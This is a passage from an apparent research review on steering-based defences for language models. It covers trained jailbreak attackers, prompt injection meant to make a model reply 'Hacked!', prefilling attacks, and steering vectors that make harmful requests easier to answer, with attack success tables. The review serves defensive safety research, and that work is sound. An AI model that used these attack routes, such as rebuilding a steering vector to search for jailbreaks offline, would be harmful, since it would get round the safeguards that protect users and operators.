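In the toy model, the plain request might have the activation (1, 4), which leads to a refusal, and the rewritten one (1, 2). The squared distance is 4, and training reduces it by moving the second activation towards the first. A similar term keeps the activations for everyday instructions where they were. The method depends on the original model refusing the plain request. If the original model would answer it, training teaches the model to answer the rewritten one too.

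Shah and colleagues compared this with training on outputs, which teaches the model to give the rewritten prompt the same response that the original model gave the plain one. Both methods used the same data for each model, about 100 pairs of harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions.

The attacker was a separate seven-billion-parameter model. It wrote a jailbreak, read the target's reply and its StrongReject score, and tried again, for up to five rounds. Reinforcement learning then made the attacker more likely to reuse approaches that had scored well. The researchers trained a new attacker for every combination of model and defence, using about 1,800 attempts on 15 harmful requests. In the test, each attacker got 40 attempts at each request, and one response scoring at least 0.5 was enough to count as a success.

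The next table compares this attacker with fixed jailbreaks on about 100 requests. Each cell gives the attack success rates in percent with no defence, with activation consistency training and with output training, in that order.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 4.5 / 0.0 | 94 / 1 / 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 2.4 / 51.0 | 100 / 14 / 36 |
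| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 11.2 / 14.3 | 88 / 33 / 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 97 / 0 / 15 |

Activation consistency training held up well on three models, fairly well on Qwen3-1.7B and poorly on Gemma. Tests with fixed jailbreaks predicted these results badly. In those tests, GPT-OSS-20B looked fairly safe without any defence, and the two kinds of training looked about equally good on Gemma.

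The attacker also did better on requests it had practised on. Against output training on Phi-4, it succeeded on 67% of the 15 practice requests and 6% of the 85 new ones. Fifteen is a small sample, but someone who wants one question answered can practise on that question, so 67% may be closer to the real risk.

The defence lowered MMLU scores by between 2.7 points on Gemma and 7.9 on GPT-OSS-20B. Shah and colleagues did not test the jailbreak defence on borderline harmless questions, so it could also cause undetected over-refusal, which ability tests missed with circuit breakers.

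Shah and colleagues measured how the training changed the activations. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's at the shared tokens and averaged the differences, which gave one direction per layer. Adding these directions to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting them from the trained model made it comply with them again. At a strength of 10, the two models had almost swapped behaviour. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero up to a strength of 5 but reached about 21% at the strongest setting. The effect was clear on both Qwen models and only partial on the other three.

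An operator could therefore try to get some of the same protection by steering with these directions. The researchers tested the steered models only on fixed jailbreaks, so it is unknown whether the protection would withstand an adaptive attacker. The trained model changes its computations at every layer in response to the prompt, and an average direction may not capture the changes that made the model hard to attack.

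### Hidden instructions are a different test

Shah and colleagues also trained models to resist prompt injection, but this defence did much worse. The attacker added text to a document that the user had asked the model to process, trying to make the model start its reply with "Hacked!". On Qwen3-8B, ready-made injections from the same benchmark succeeded 0.7% of the time after activation consistency training. A trained attacker, given eight attempts at each of 108 test examples, succeeded on 59.3% of them. On Gemma, the figures were 2.0% and at least 96%.

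A defence against jailbreaks can rely on the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. That tendency doesn't help against an injected instruction to write a harmless word. The model should ignore the instruction and finish the user's task rather than refuse, so a refusal direction is unsuited to this problem. Conversely, a defence that resists injections may do nothing against jailbreaks.

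The injection attacker also had about 19,200 practice attempts, more than ten times as many as the jailbreak attacker, although it used a smaller model. Its goal was easier too, because the reply only had to begin with one specific word. The experiments can't show how much each difference affected the results.

*CounterSteer*, which also defends against hidden instructions, steers the model instead of retraining it. The weakest of its three attackers only tries different wordings, and Shah and colleagues' attacker most resembles that one. The second has a rebuilt copy of the steering vector, and the third has the real vector. Jailbreak tests with these two would show how much the defence depends on secrecy. If the attacker with the copy does nearly as well as the one with the real vector, keeping the vector secret protects very little.

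### How much searching is enough?

The harder an attacker tries and fails, the stronger the evidence that a defence is robust. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts fails 67% of the time, one with 90 fails 16% of the time, and one with 500 almost never fails. A defence can therefore look strong against PAIR's 20 queries but be nearly useless against an attacker who sends 500. Real attempts aren't independent, because the attacker learns from earlier ones. This usually helps the attacker, but a search can also get stuck repeating an approach that doesn't work.

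The number of requests also limits the conclusion. The trained attacker succeeded on none of the 85 new requests against the defended Qwen3-8B, but its true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 4%. That bound applies only to this attacker and this budget.

The trained attacker seems to have been weaker than it could have been. On Qwen3-1.7B with output training, it succeeded on 36% of requests with 40 attempts at each, while fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 51%, so it would have done better by replaying the fixed prompts. Shah and colleagues also found that training the attacker on 100 requests gave worse results than training it on 15, which suggests that the training was hard to get right and that a better method might find more successful attacks.

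For the injection tests, the researchers based the training budget on when the attacker stopped improving against undefended models. This makes the comparison fair, since every defence faces the same effort, but it is a poor way to decide when to stop because an attacker could need far longer to find a weakness in a defended model. Plotting attack success against the number of attempts on the defended model would be more informative. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final success rate is too low.

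Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, which is a reason to expect such increases. None of the steering tests above used an attack that was both designed around the defence and allowed many black-box queries.

The operator of a hosted model can limit how many queries each user sends, and could reasonably argue that a realistic attacker gets only a few. That argument is weaker for a steered version of a public model, because an attacker can rebuild a copy, search for jailbreaks on it for as long as they like, and send the hosted model only the prompts that worked.

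## Do the defences hold when the attacker writes the start of the answer?

The defences mostly fail when the attacker writes the start of the answer. With a short opening, AlphaSteer let through 14% to 88% of attacks and CAST let through 43% to 75%, depending on the model and the requests. With a 500-token opening, neither gave much protection. The model usually still represents the request as harmful in these cases, so a defence that keeps acting while the model processes the answer can do much better.

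### What a prefill changes

In most jailbreaks, the attacker changes the request and the model writes the whole answer. In prefilling, the attacker can leave the request as it is and write the first $k$ tokens of the answer. The model then continues as if those words were its own. With $x$ for the request and $\hat{y}$ for the attacker's tokens, the first token the model chooses is

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x,\ \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k)$$

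In the models discussed here, an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The request comes before the prefill, so the prefill doesn't change the request's activations. A gate that reads the end of the request therefore gives the same score with any prefill as with none. Other jailbreaks can lower that score because they change the text the gate reads.

To prefill an answer, an attacker needs an interface that lets the caller write part of the model's turn, such as the one Anthropic offered when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Claude models in 2024. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues prefilled answers by the later Claude Sonnet 4 in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025). Someone who runs an open model can turn off the steering, so the threat to a steering defence comes mainly from hosted models that accept partly written answers. An operator can remove this threat by not accepting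 such answers.

An attacker who can't prefill the answer can still ask the model to begin it in a certain way. That instruction is part of the prompt, so a gate can check it and the model can decline to follow it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports results for prefix injection, which seems to be this kind of attack because the attacker controls only the prompt. The gated defence cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 5% on Falcon-Mamba, from 98% to 14% on Mistral-7B, and from 47.5% to 27.5% on RWKV-6. The results are good on two of the three models, but they don't show that the defence would withstand real prefilling.

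### Why the first words matter so much

The probability of a whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose a harmful answer starts with five tokens that agree to the request. If the first has a probability of 0.1% and each of the next four has a probability of 90%, the model writes this opening about 0.07% of the time. Nearly all the protection comes from the low probability of the first token. If an attacker writes all five, the model doesn't have to generate that unlikely token, and it has little tendency to stop after the opening.

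In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They measured the probability each model gave to each successive token of harmful answers to harmful requests. The first token was by far the least likely, and the later ones became much more predictable. Safety training had mostly made the first token less likely. From the second token to the eighth, the safety-trained Llama-3-8B gave the harmful text about the same probability as the version without safety training did, and sometimes a higher one.

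Training a model to refuse partway through an answer helps, but the protection weakens as the attacker writes more of the answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers from four collections. The ordinary model refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time, while a version trained to refuse mid-answer refused 47% to 61% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which they consider strongly trained to refuse mid-answer, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

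### AlphaSteer and CAST under short and long prefills

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) reports the most direct test of steering defences. The researchers used 572 harmful requests from three collections and compared a short fixed prefill with one of 500 tokens. A classifier judged only the text that the model added, so the attacker's own words didn't count as a success. The researchers measured over-refusal separately, on harmless requests without a prefill.

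The table gives attack success rates in percent on the largest collection, 313 requests from StrongREJECT. Each cell under a model name gives the rate for the short prefill, then the rate for the 500-token prefill. The last column gives the share of safe XSTest questions that Llama, Gemma and Qwen refused, in that order. "Halting" and "rethinking" are two defences from *Any-Depth Alignment*, described below.

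| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Safe questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 / 90.4 | 82.7 / 92.3 | 77.3 / 91.7 | 7.6 / 12.0 / 6.0 |
| Refusal direction on every input | 42.8 / 87.5 | 85.6 / 93.9 | 82.8 / 91.1 | 60.8 / 80.0 / 27.6 |
| CAST | 53.4 / 86.9 | 59.1 / 77.6 | 74.1 / 89.5 | 6.8 / 16.8 / 6.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 20.5 / 89.8 | 83.1 / 93.6 | 56.9 / 85.6 | 8.0 / 17.6 / 46.0 |
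| Rethinking | 1.0 / 6.4 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 40.8 / 37.6 / 48.0 |
| Halting | 0.3 / 0.3 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 8.4 / 60.4 / 40.8 |
| J-Anchor | 1.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 7.6 / 16.0 / 6.4 |

Without a prefill, the undefended models gave harmful answers to at most 1.9% of these requests, so the prefill caused nearly all the harm.

AlphaSteer gave substantial protection only on Llama with the short prefill, where it cut the success rate by about two thirds, and that protection disappeared with the 500-token prefill. On Gemma it made no real difference with either prefill. On Qwen it helped somewhat against the short prefill but refused 46% of the harmless questions. The Qwen version was therefore probably poorly fitted to the model, and its results may understate how well AlphaSteer can work on Qwen. CAST rarely refused harmless questions, but most attacks still succeeded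 against it.

The refusal direction has no gate, so it was active on every input, and it also failed. On Gemma, it made the model refuse 80% of the safe questions, but 85.6% of the prefilled attacks still succeeded. Steering that is strong enough to make a model refuse safe questions can therefore be too weak once the answer has started. Defences that steer in this direction might still have failed with a perfect gate.

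The 500-token test is harsher than many real attacks because the attacker must already have a long piece of harmful text on the right subject. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues got theirs from a GPT model that they had fine-tuned to misbehave, and someone who has such a model may not need to attack another one. The short prefill doesn't require any harmful text, and it defeated CAST on all three models and AlphaSteer on two.

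### The model still represents the request as harmful

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a July 2026 study by Alex Kwon, tested whether a model that continues a prefilled answer has failed to recognise the harm. Kwon trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless requests at the last token before the answer, in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short prefill reduced refusals from 100 of 100 harmful requests to 3. The probe gave the harmful requests that the model now answered an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

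The prefill can't change activations that come before it, so the score could not change. The high starting score is the informative result, because it shows that the model had not misclassified these requests as harmless, as it might if they were well disguised.

The harm reading still had some influence on refusals when the prefill was weaker. Kwon tried a less committal opening, and the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. The harm score predicted which requests it would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 (0.5 is chance), depending on the layer. A strong prefill seems to outweigh the harm reading without removing it.

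Much of a prefill's effect comes from language models' ordinary tendency to continue a text the way it began. When Kwon blocked the early answer tokens from attending to the prefilled ones, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. In a version of the model without safety training, the same intervention cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. That version had no trained refusal to suppress, so the prefill must have been working in a more general way.

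Yang and colleagues tracked the refusal and harmfulness signals token by token through the prefill. Both weakened, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the prefill, it had dropped to about the level seen for harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal stayed above that level and remained detectable as the model continued. The refusal signal recovered more strongly during the answer when the attack failed.

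*Align in Depth* seems to say the opposite, that harmful and harmless answers become harder to tell apart as they get longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* suggests why both can be true. The activations for the two kinds of answer became more mixed with length at the most recent token. But when the researchers inserted the template tokens that normally introduce the model's turn, the activations at those tokens became easier to separate. The information was still available to the model, but it was harder to detect at an ordinary token in the middle of an answer.

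### Restoring refusal after the answer has begun

If the harm signal survives, a defence could use it to bring refusal back. Kwon tested whether this is possible by comparing the model's activations early in the answer with and without the prefill. The difference between the two averages is

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{refusing}} - \bar{h}_{\text{prefilled}}$$

Kwon computed $d$ from 260 harmful requests and added it to the early part of the answers to 100 others. Refusals rose from about 0% to 74%, and adding it throughout the answer brought them to 78%. A random vector of the same length had no effect. On Phi-3-mini, the same procedure brought refusals to 69%, compared with 2% for the random vector. On harmless requests with the same prefill, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%.

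Where the vector is added also matters. In a separate comparison, Kwon used the harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests. Adding it only to the answer, including the prefilled words, restored refusal on 48% of harmful requests and caused it on 12% of harmless ones. Adding it at every token, including the request, raised these figures to 58% and 40%. Steering the request makes the model treat a harmless question as harmful, which would help explain why defences that steer at every token over-refuse so much.

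This is only a demonstration, because Kwon computed $d$ from the same prefill it was meant to counter. A different prefill may need different or stronger steering. Steering along the harmfulness direction at a fixed strength restored refusal on 86% of requests after a very short prefill, but on only 6% to 12% after a longer, more committal one. The study also used small models and mostly counted refusals by matching phrases, although a separate check found that harmful content fell as refusals rose.

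Yang and colleagues' own defence adjusts the steering strength for each request and each token. It records how strongly the model reacts to the request before the prefill starts, then tries to keep the refusal signal from falling while the model reads the prefill and writes the rest of the answer.

The researchers first use lists of words to find directions for refusal and harmfulness. Each word in a model's vocabulary has an output vector $u$, and the model tends to produce the word when its final activation points along $u$. To find the matching direction in a middle layer, the researchers compute $J^\top u$, where the matrix $J$ describes how a small change in that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. They combine the directions for words such as "sorry" and "cannot" into a few refusal axes $a_1, \dots, a_r$, and those for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" into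 one harmfulness axis.

Next, they score each activation against harmless text:

$$z_i(h) = \frac{\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} \cdot a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless conversations, so a score of 0 is average for harmless text and a score of 2 is two standard deviations above average. The defence takes its first readings at the template token that marks the start of the model's turn, just before the prefill. At each of three layers, it takes the larger of the main refusal score and the harmfulness score. It acts only if the average of these three values exceeds 0.75.

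For a request that passes this gate, each refusal axis gets a target

$$z_i^* = \rho\, \max\big(z_i^{\text{start}},\, z_{\text{harm}}^{\text{start}}\big)$$

and the defence adds enough of each axis to close any gap:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \sum_i \sigma_i \max\big(0,\; z_i^* - z_i(h)\big)\, a_i$$

Suppose there is one refusal axis and the starting scores are 2 for refusal and 1.5 for harmfulness. With $\rho = 3$, the target is 6. If the score has fallen to 1 at some prefilled token and $\sigma$ is 0.02, the defence adds a push of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 times the length of the activation. At a token that already scores 6, it adds nothing. Once the model is generating its own tokens, the defence adds a push only where the score has fallen below its starting level.

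Yang and colleagues call this restoration, but they set $\rho$ to 2 or 3, which puts the target well above the original refusal signal. A target that high may be necessary to overcome the model's tendency to continue an answer that has already begun.

This defence had the best results of any steering method in the test. Across the three collections and the three models in the table, at most 3.8% of attacks succeeded with the short prefill and 2.5% with the long one. Over-refusal on XSTest rose by at most four percentage points, and accuracy on mathematics problems stayed close to that of the undefended models. The defence was weaker on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where 11.5% of long-prefill attacks using StrongREJECT requests succeeded, compared with 90.7% without the defence.

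The researchers also replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With random directions under the same rule, the short prefill attack still succeeded 49.5% of the time on Llama and 45.4% on Qwen3.5, so the choice of direction matters on those models. On Gemma, random directions cut the success rate to 0.3%. The defence could be protecting Gemma by disrupting the model in general, so the low success rate isn't evidence that it restored refusal specifically.

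An ordinary difference-in-means direction did nearly as well as the word-based axes. Under the same kind of rule, it held attack success on the three models to at most 1.3% with the short prefill and 4.5% with the long one. The researchers chose its strength and gate threshold using results on the same attack collections, so these figures somewhat overstate how well it works. Even so, it did far better than the constant refusal direction in the table. Difference-in-means directions seem to be good enough to stop a prefill attack if the defence applies them at many layers and adjusts the steering at every token.

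The prefill can't affect the gate, because the gate reads the model's turn marker before the prefill begins. But an attacker could disguise the request as well as prefill the answer, and the requests in these tests were plainly worded. If the disguise lowered both starting scores enough, the gate would stay shut and the defence would not be applied. The tests were also static, because the prefills were prepared in advance rather than refined against J-Anchor.

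### Retraining the model and checking partway through

A defence against ordinary jailbreaks doesn't automatically extend to prefilling, even if it gives the model several separate routes to refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models over ten rounds to develop such routes. In each round they find a direction that controls refusal, erase it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse anyway. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions that span everything found so far, the erasure is

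$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

The model then has to find a way to refuse without using any of the ten directions. On Llama-3-8B, this cut the average success rate of six jailbreaks in the prompt from 10.9% to 0.5%, even though the researchers optimised three of the attacks directly against the defended model. Erasing all ten directions afterwards raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%.

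Coalson and Hong treat prefilling as a separate threat model. They tested it by writing the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer for five models. Their training cut the attack's average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, the rate was at most 5.5% on both Gemma-2 models and Qwen2.5-14B, but still between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B, which accounts for about four fifths of the remaining successes.

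The model that did best against prompt jailbreaks did worst against prefills. The training data may explain part of this, since it pairs harmful requests with complete refusals and has no examples of the model recovering from a harmful opening. Having several ways to begin a refusal helps little when the attacker has already written the first words of the answer. But the same data worked on other models, so it can't be the whole explanation.

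DeepAlign, the method in *Align in Depth*, trains models to recover partway through a harmful answer. Its developers first rewrite each harmful request as a similar harmless one and collect a model's answer to it. Training then moves the activations of harmful answers towards those that lead to safe answers, while leaving activations on harmless text unchanged. The model learns to turn towards a relevant, harmless answer instead of a stock refusal. *Bleeding Pathways* (2026), the published version, reports that DeepAlign reduced the success of nine jailbreaks to low or near-zero levels, with a loss of less than 1% on standard tasks. These results cover jailbreaks in general, so they are only indirect evidence about prefilling, though the method targets the weakness that prefilling exploits.

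The two defences in *Any-Depth Alignment* neither change the model's weights nor steer its activations. They rely on the finding that the template tokens that introduce the model's turn bring out its assessment of the text so far. The rethinking version pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, inserts these template tokens, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the new text contains a refusal, the defence returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise it discards the new text and continues the original answer. The halting version reads the activation at the inserted tokens with a linear probe and stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

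Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report that halting kept refusal rates near 100% on open models with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Rethinking doesn't need access to activations, so they could also test it on Claude Sonnet 4, where it raised refusal rates above 95% even with 500-token prefills. This suggests the effect isn't limited to small open models.

They also report that halting causes almost no over-refusal, but in Yang and colleagues' test (see the table above) it refused 8.4% of the safe questions on Llama, 60.4% on Gemma and 40.8% on Qwen. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B, but Yang and colleagues used newer Gemma and Qwen models, and the probe may need careful fitting for each model. Both groups found that halting stops most prefilled attacks, and in Yang and colleagues' test halting and rethinking were far more effective than conventional steering.

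### Must a gate that reads one layer fail?

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, published in June, argues that the failure of gated steering is built into its design. Laid out step by step, the argument is:

1. The defence decides whether to act by comparing the activation at one layer with a benign reference, such as a region or a set of directions typical of harmless text.
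2. If the activation fits the reference, the defence does nothing.
3. Some attacks produce an activation that fits the reference at that layer while the model goes on to give a harmful answer.
4. The defence therefore does nothing against those attacks. Checking again at every token doesn't help as long as the activation keeps fitting the reference.

The first two steps describe how such a gate works, and the conclusion follows if an attack of the kind in step 3 exists. The argument is valid but is of little use on its own, because any detector fails on attacks that it classifies as harmless. The important question is whether a particular attack, such as prefilling, produces an activation that the gate classifies as harmless.

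Mitra originally supported that claim with experiments. In November 2026, Mitra added a note to the paper saying that, because of errors in the evaluation code, its empirical results are not supported, including the finding about prefilling and the results of the proposed remedy. Mitra also wrote that the general argument is theoretical and doesn't depend on the experiments. That is true of the claim that a gate fails if an attack makes the activation look benign. But the paper's proof sketch relies on the withdrawn experiments for the claim that prefilling does this, so the argument is no longer supported when applied to prefilling.

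The sketch also covers cases where the activation lies outside the benign reference and the defence reacts, but fails because its learned correction points the wrong way. The sketch treats these as cases where the gate doesn't act, but that doesn't follow from the first two steps.

As a remedy, Mitra proposes a probe that reads the first few tokens the model writes after the prefill. The harm may be easier to detect there, but the probe still relies on an activation, so by the same argument it would fail against an attack that made those tokens look benign.

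Whether prefilling satisfies step 3 depends on where the gate reads. If it reads the request before the prefill, the activation is the same as for the plain request, and Kwon's probe scored plain harmful requests as strongly harmful. Step 3 therefore fails, and a prefill can't get past such a gate. The gate would still have its ordinary weaknesses. Kwon's probe, for example, gave an average score of only 0.49 to unsafe requests worded differently from its training examples.

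If the gate instead treats the prefill as part of the prompt and reads activations at its last token, the attacker can influence the reading. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the outcome then depends on which signal the gate uses. At that token, the refusal signal had faded to the level of harmless requests, so a gate that mainly measures refusal could miss the attack. The harmfulness signal had weakened but was still above the level of harmless requests, so a sensitive harmfulness gate might catch it. AlphaSteer learns its score from activations at the last token of whole prompts, which mostly reflect whether the model will refuse, so it could be vulnerable if an operator includes the prefill in the prompt it scores.

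No one has yet reliably measured how a prefill changes AlphaSteer's or CAST's gate scores. The constant refusal direction also fails, even though it has no gate, which suggests that gate errors are at most part of the problem. Researchers could separate gate errors from failures of the steering push by recording the gate's score before and after the prefill, then repeating the attack with the gate forced fully open. If the attack still succeeded, the push itself would be failing, and a better gate alone wouldn't fix it.

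## Can steering make a model easier to jailbreak?

Steering can make a model much easier to jailbreak, even when the operator adds the vector for a harmless purpose such as reducing needless refusals or producing valid JSON. In one test, a vector meant to make Llama-3-8B more helpful raised its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%, without any jailbreak. In other tests, most of the increase in harmful answers appeared only when jailbreaks were used, so a steered model can pass an ordinary safety check despite having lost much of its resistance to them. Vectors that push towards refusal have the opposite effect, but it is unclear how much of the loss they would offset in a deployment that uses both.

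### How a harmless vector weakens refusal

Suppose a model refuses when some score $q \cdot h$ of the activation passes a threshold. Adding a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the score to

$$q \cdot (h + \alpha v) = q \cdot h + \alpha\,(q \cdot v)$$

If $q \cdot v$ is negative, every request loses the same amount of score, whatever the operator wanted $v$ to do.

The toy model refuses a request when the second number of the request's activation is at least 3. A plain harmful request is at (1, 4), and a weak jailbreak has moved a second one to (1, 3.2), so the model refuses both. Adding a JSON vector of (2, −0.5) mostly changes the first number, but it moves the two requests to (3, 3.5) and (3, 2.7). The model still refuses the plain request but now answers the jailbroken one, so testing only plain requests would not reveal the problem.

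### Attacks on models steered for helpfulness and JSON

*Steering Externalities* tests two such vectors, a compliance vector and a JSON vector, on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The compliance vector comes from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. It is the direction that separates the two kinds of answer, found as in CAST but with the sign reversed so that it pushes towards compliance instead of refusal. The JSON vector is the average difference in activations between instructions with and without a request for JSON output.

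Both vectors worked as intended. On Gemma, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. The researchers then sent each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench without a jailbreak. The compliance vector caused the jump in attack success rate on Llama-3, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2's rate from 0% to 11.5%.

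They also ran black-box attacks that revise their prompts using the steered model's replies. One of these, CoP, has a language model combine several persuasion strategies. These are the success rates on Llama-2:

| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.8% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

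The CoP result is clear. The four PAIR and TAP differences are two to seven requests each, which could be chance, though all four are increases.

The measured size of the effect also depends on which classifier judges the responses. On a second set of harmful requests, the compliance vector lowered Llama-3's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one classifier and from 86% to 30% according to another. The JSON vector lowered refusal rates across the three models by 2 to 15 percentage points according to the first classifier and by 3 to 5 according to the second. Their results for the unsteered model differ too much to establish how large the drop is, but both show a drop on every model.

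### Safe on plain requests, weaker under jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, looked for the toy example's pattern in four models. They used five methods to steer the models away from over-refusal, then measured safety on plain harmful requests and on similar requests combined with jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak test paired each of 25 ready-made prompts with each of 100 requests, giving 2,500 inputs per model.

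In the table, safety is 100 minus a harm score from the classifier Llama Guard 2. Each cell gives the unsteered model's safety score, followed by the range of changes, in points, across the five methods.

| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbroken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
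| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

Safety on plain requests mostly stayed the same, with some real losses on the two Llama models. Under jailbreaks, safety fell with every method on every model. The smallest drop, 5 points on Qwen, came from a method that also badly damaged the model's fluency.

All five methods behind these results included a precaution. For four of them, Goyal and Daumé III added plain harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples. The fifth removes the true refusal direction from its steering vector. Leaving out the extra examples made little difference to jailbreak resistance. This may be because plain requests are so far above the threshold that steering doesn't push them below it, so examples of them provide little information about requests near the threshold.

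The attacks were static, so an attacker who searched against the steered model could presumably do more damage.

### Do the first words of the answer explain it?

The researchers changed only the steering in these comparisons, so the results show that steering causes the loss. The evidence about how it does so is weaker.

*Steering Externalities* proposes that the vectors make the model less likely to open with a refusal, and that a response that starts without refusing tends to continue that way. The researchers measured how much steering changed the next-token probabilities at each position in 125 harmful answers. For both vectors, the change was largest over the first few tokens.

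This fits the explanation but doesn't test it. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so any vector that reduces refusals, whatever its mechanism, would probably change those tokens most. A causal test would be to steer only the first few tokens, then only the later ones, and compare the attack success rates.

The same researchers suggest that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. On a two-dimensional map of Llama-3's activations, 60.8% of harmful requests fell on the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector. If this caused the loss of refusals, I would expect the two vectors to do similar damage, but by the second classifier's count, refusals of harmful requests fell by 56 points with one and 3 points with the other.

 

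Goyal and Daumé III offer similar evidence. On their maps, harmful requests that use a jailbreak lie close to harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would affect both. This evidence is also observational, and two-dimensional maps can hide differences that the model uses.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain it?

A simpler explanation is that some vectors happen to point partly against the refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They steered the models towards or away from nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. They sent each request on its own and in two templates, one that forbids the usual refusal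 phrases and one that dictates the first sentence of the answer.

Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points without a template, but with one, the changes ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks easier, while steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them harder, so a vector's effect on safety is hard to predict from its purpose.

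Cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor of the change in attack success. With the template that dictates the first sentence, the correlation between the two was between −0.92 and −0.95 on the five larger models. The 3B model showed no such relationship with that template, but it did in the other two conditions. Each correlation was calculated from only nine vectors.

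To test whether this overlap causes the safety effect, Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction before adding it, as Surgical does with its own vector. In the toy example, this changes (2, −0.5) to (2, 0), which removes the whole problem. In the real models, it reduced the average size of the safety effect by only 11% on the 3B model and 15% to 25% on the others. The overlap therefore causes part of the effect, but much less than the correlations suggest. A vector that opposes the refusal direction may also oppose other directions involved in refusal, or later layers may recreate the removed part.

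Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, followed this up by learning which direction to remove. They searched for a direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests while limiting changes to the vector's intended effect and to refusals of harmless requests. Their method, CAST, is unrelated to the gated defence of the same name. The table gives average attack success rates for three trait vectors over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

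| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing one learned direction from the steering vectors reversed nearly all of the increase in jailbreak success, and in some cases more than all of it. The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average. The search for this direction used no GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR prompts, but removing it also helped against those attacks. With PAIR, for example, the original vectors raised attack success by 5.5 to 8.2 points, while the corrected ones raised it by 1.4 to 2.1.

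This is the strongest causal evidence that an operator can separate a vector's harm to safety from its benefit, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the harm. Subtracting part of a vector is the same as adding a vector in the opposite direction, and the search favours additions that increase refusal. Both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering, so the correction must have done more than undo the original harm.

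The correction also has to be fitted to each vector. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for three traits and removed that average from a sycophancy vector, the vector still raised attack success by 4.7 points, compared with 10.6 without the correction. Even a vector for shorter answers needed correcting, because it raised average attack success on Qwen2.5-7B by 8 points, although it made GCG prompts less successful.

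Some of the loss of safety may occur whichever direction is used. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Vectors from untrusted sources can also be harmful, so operators should test them before use.

### What if a deployment uses both kinds of vector?

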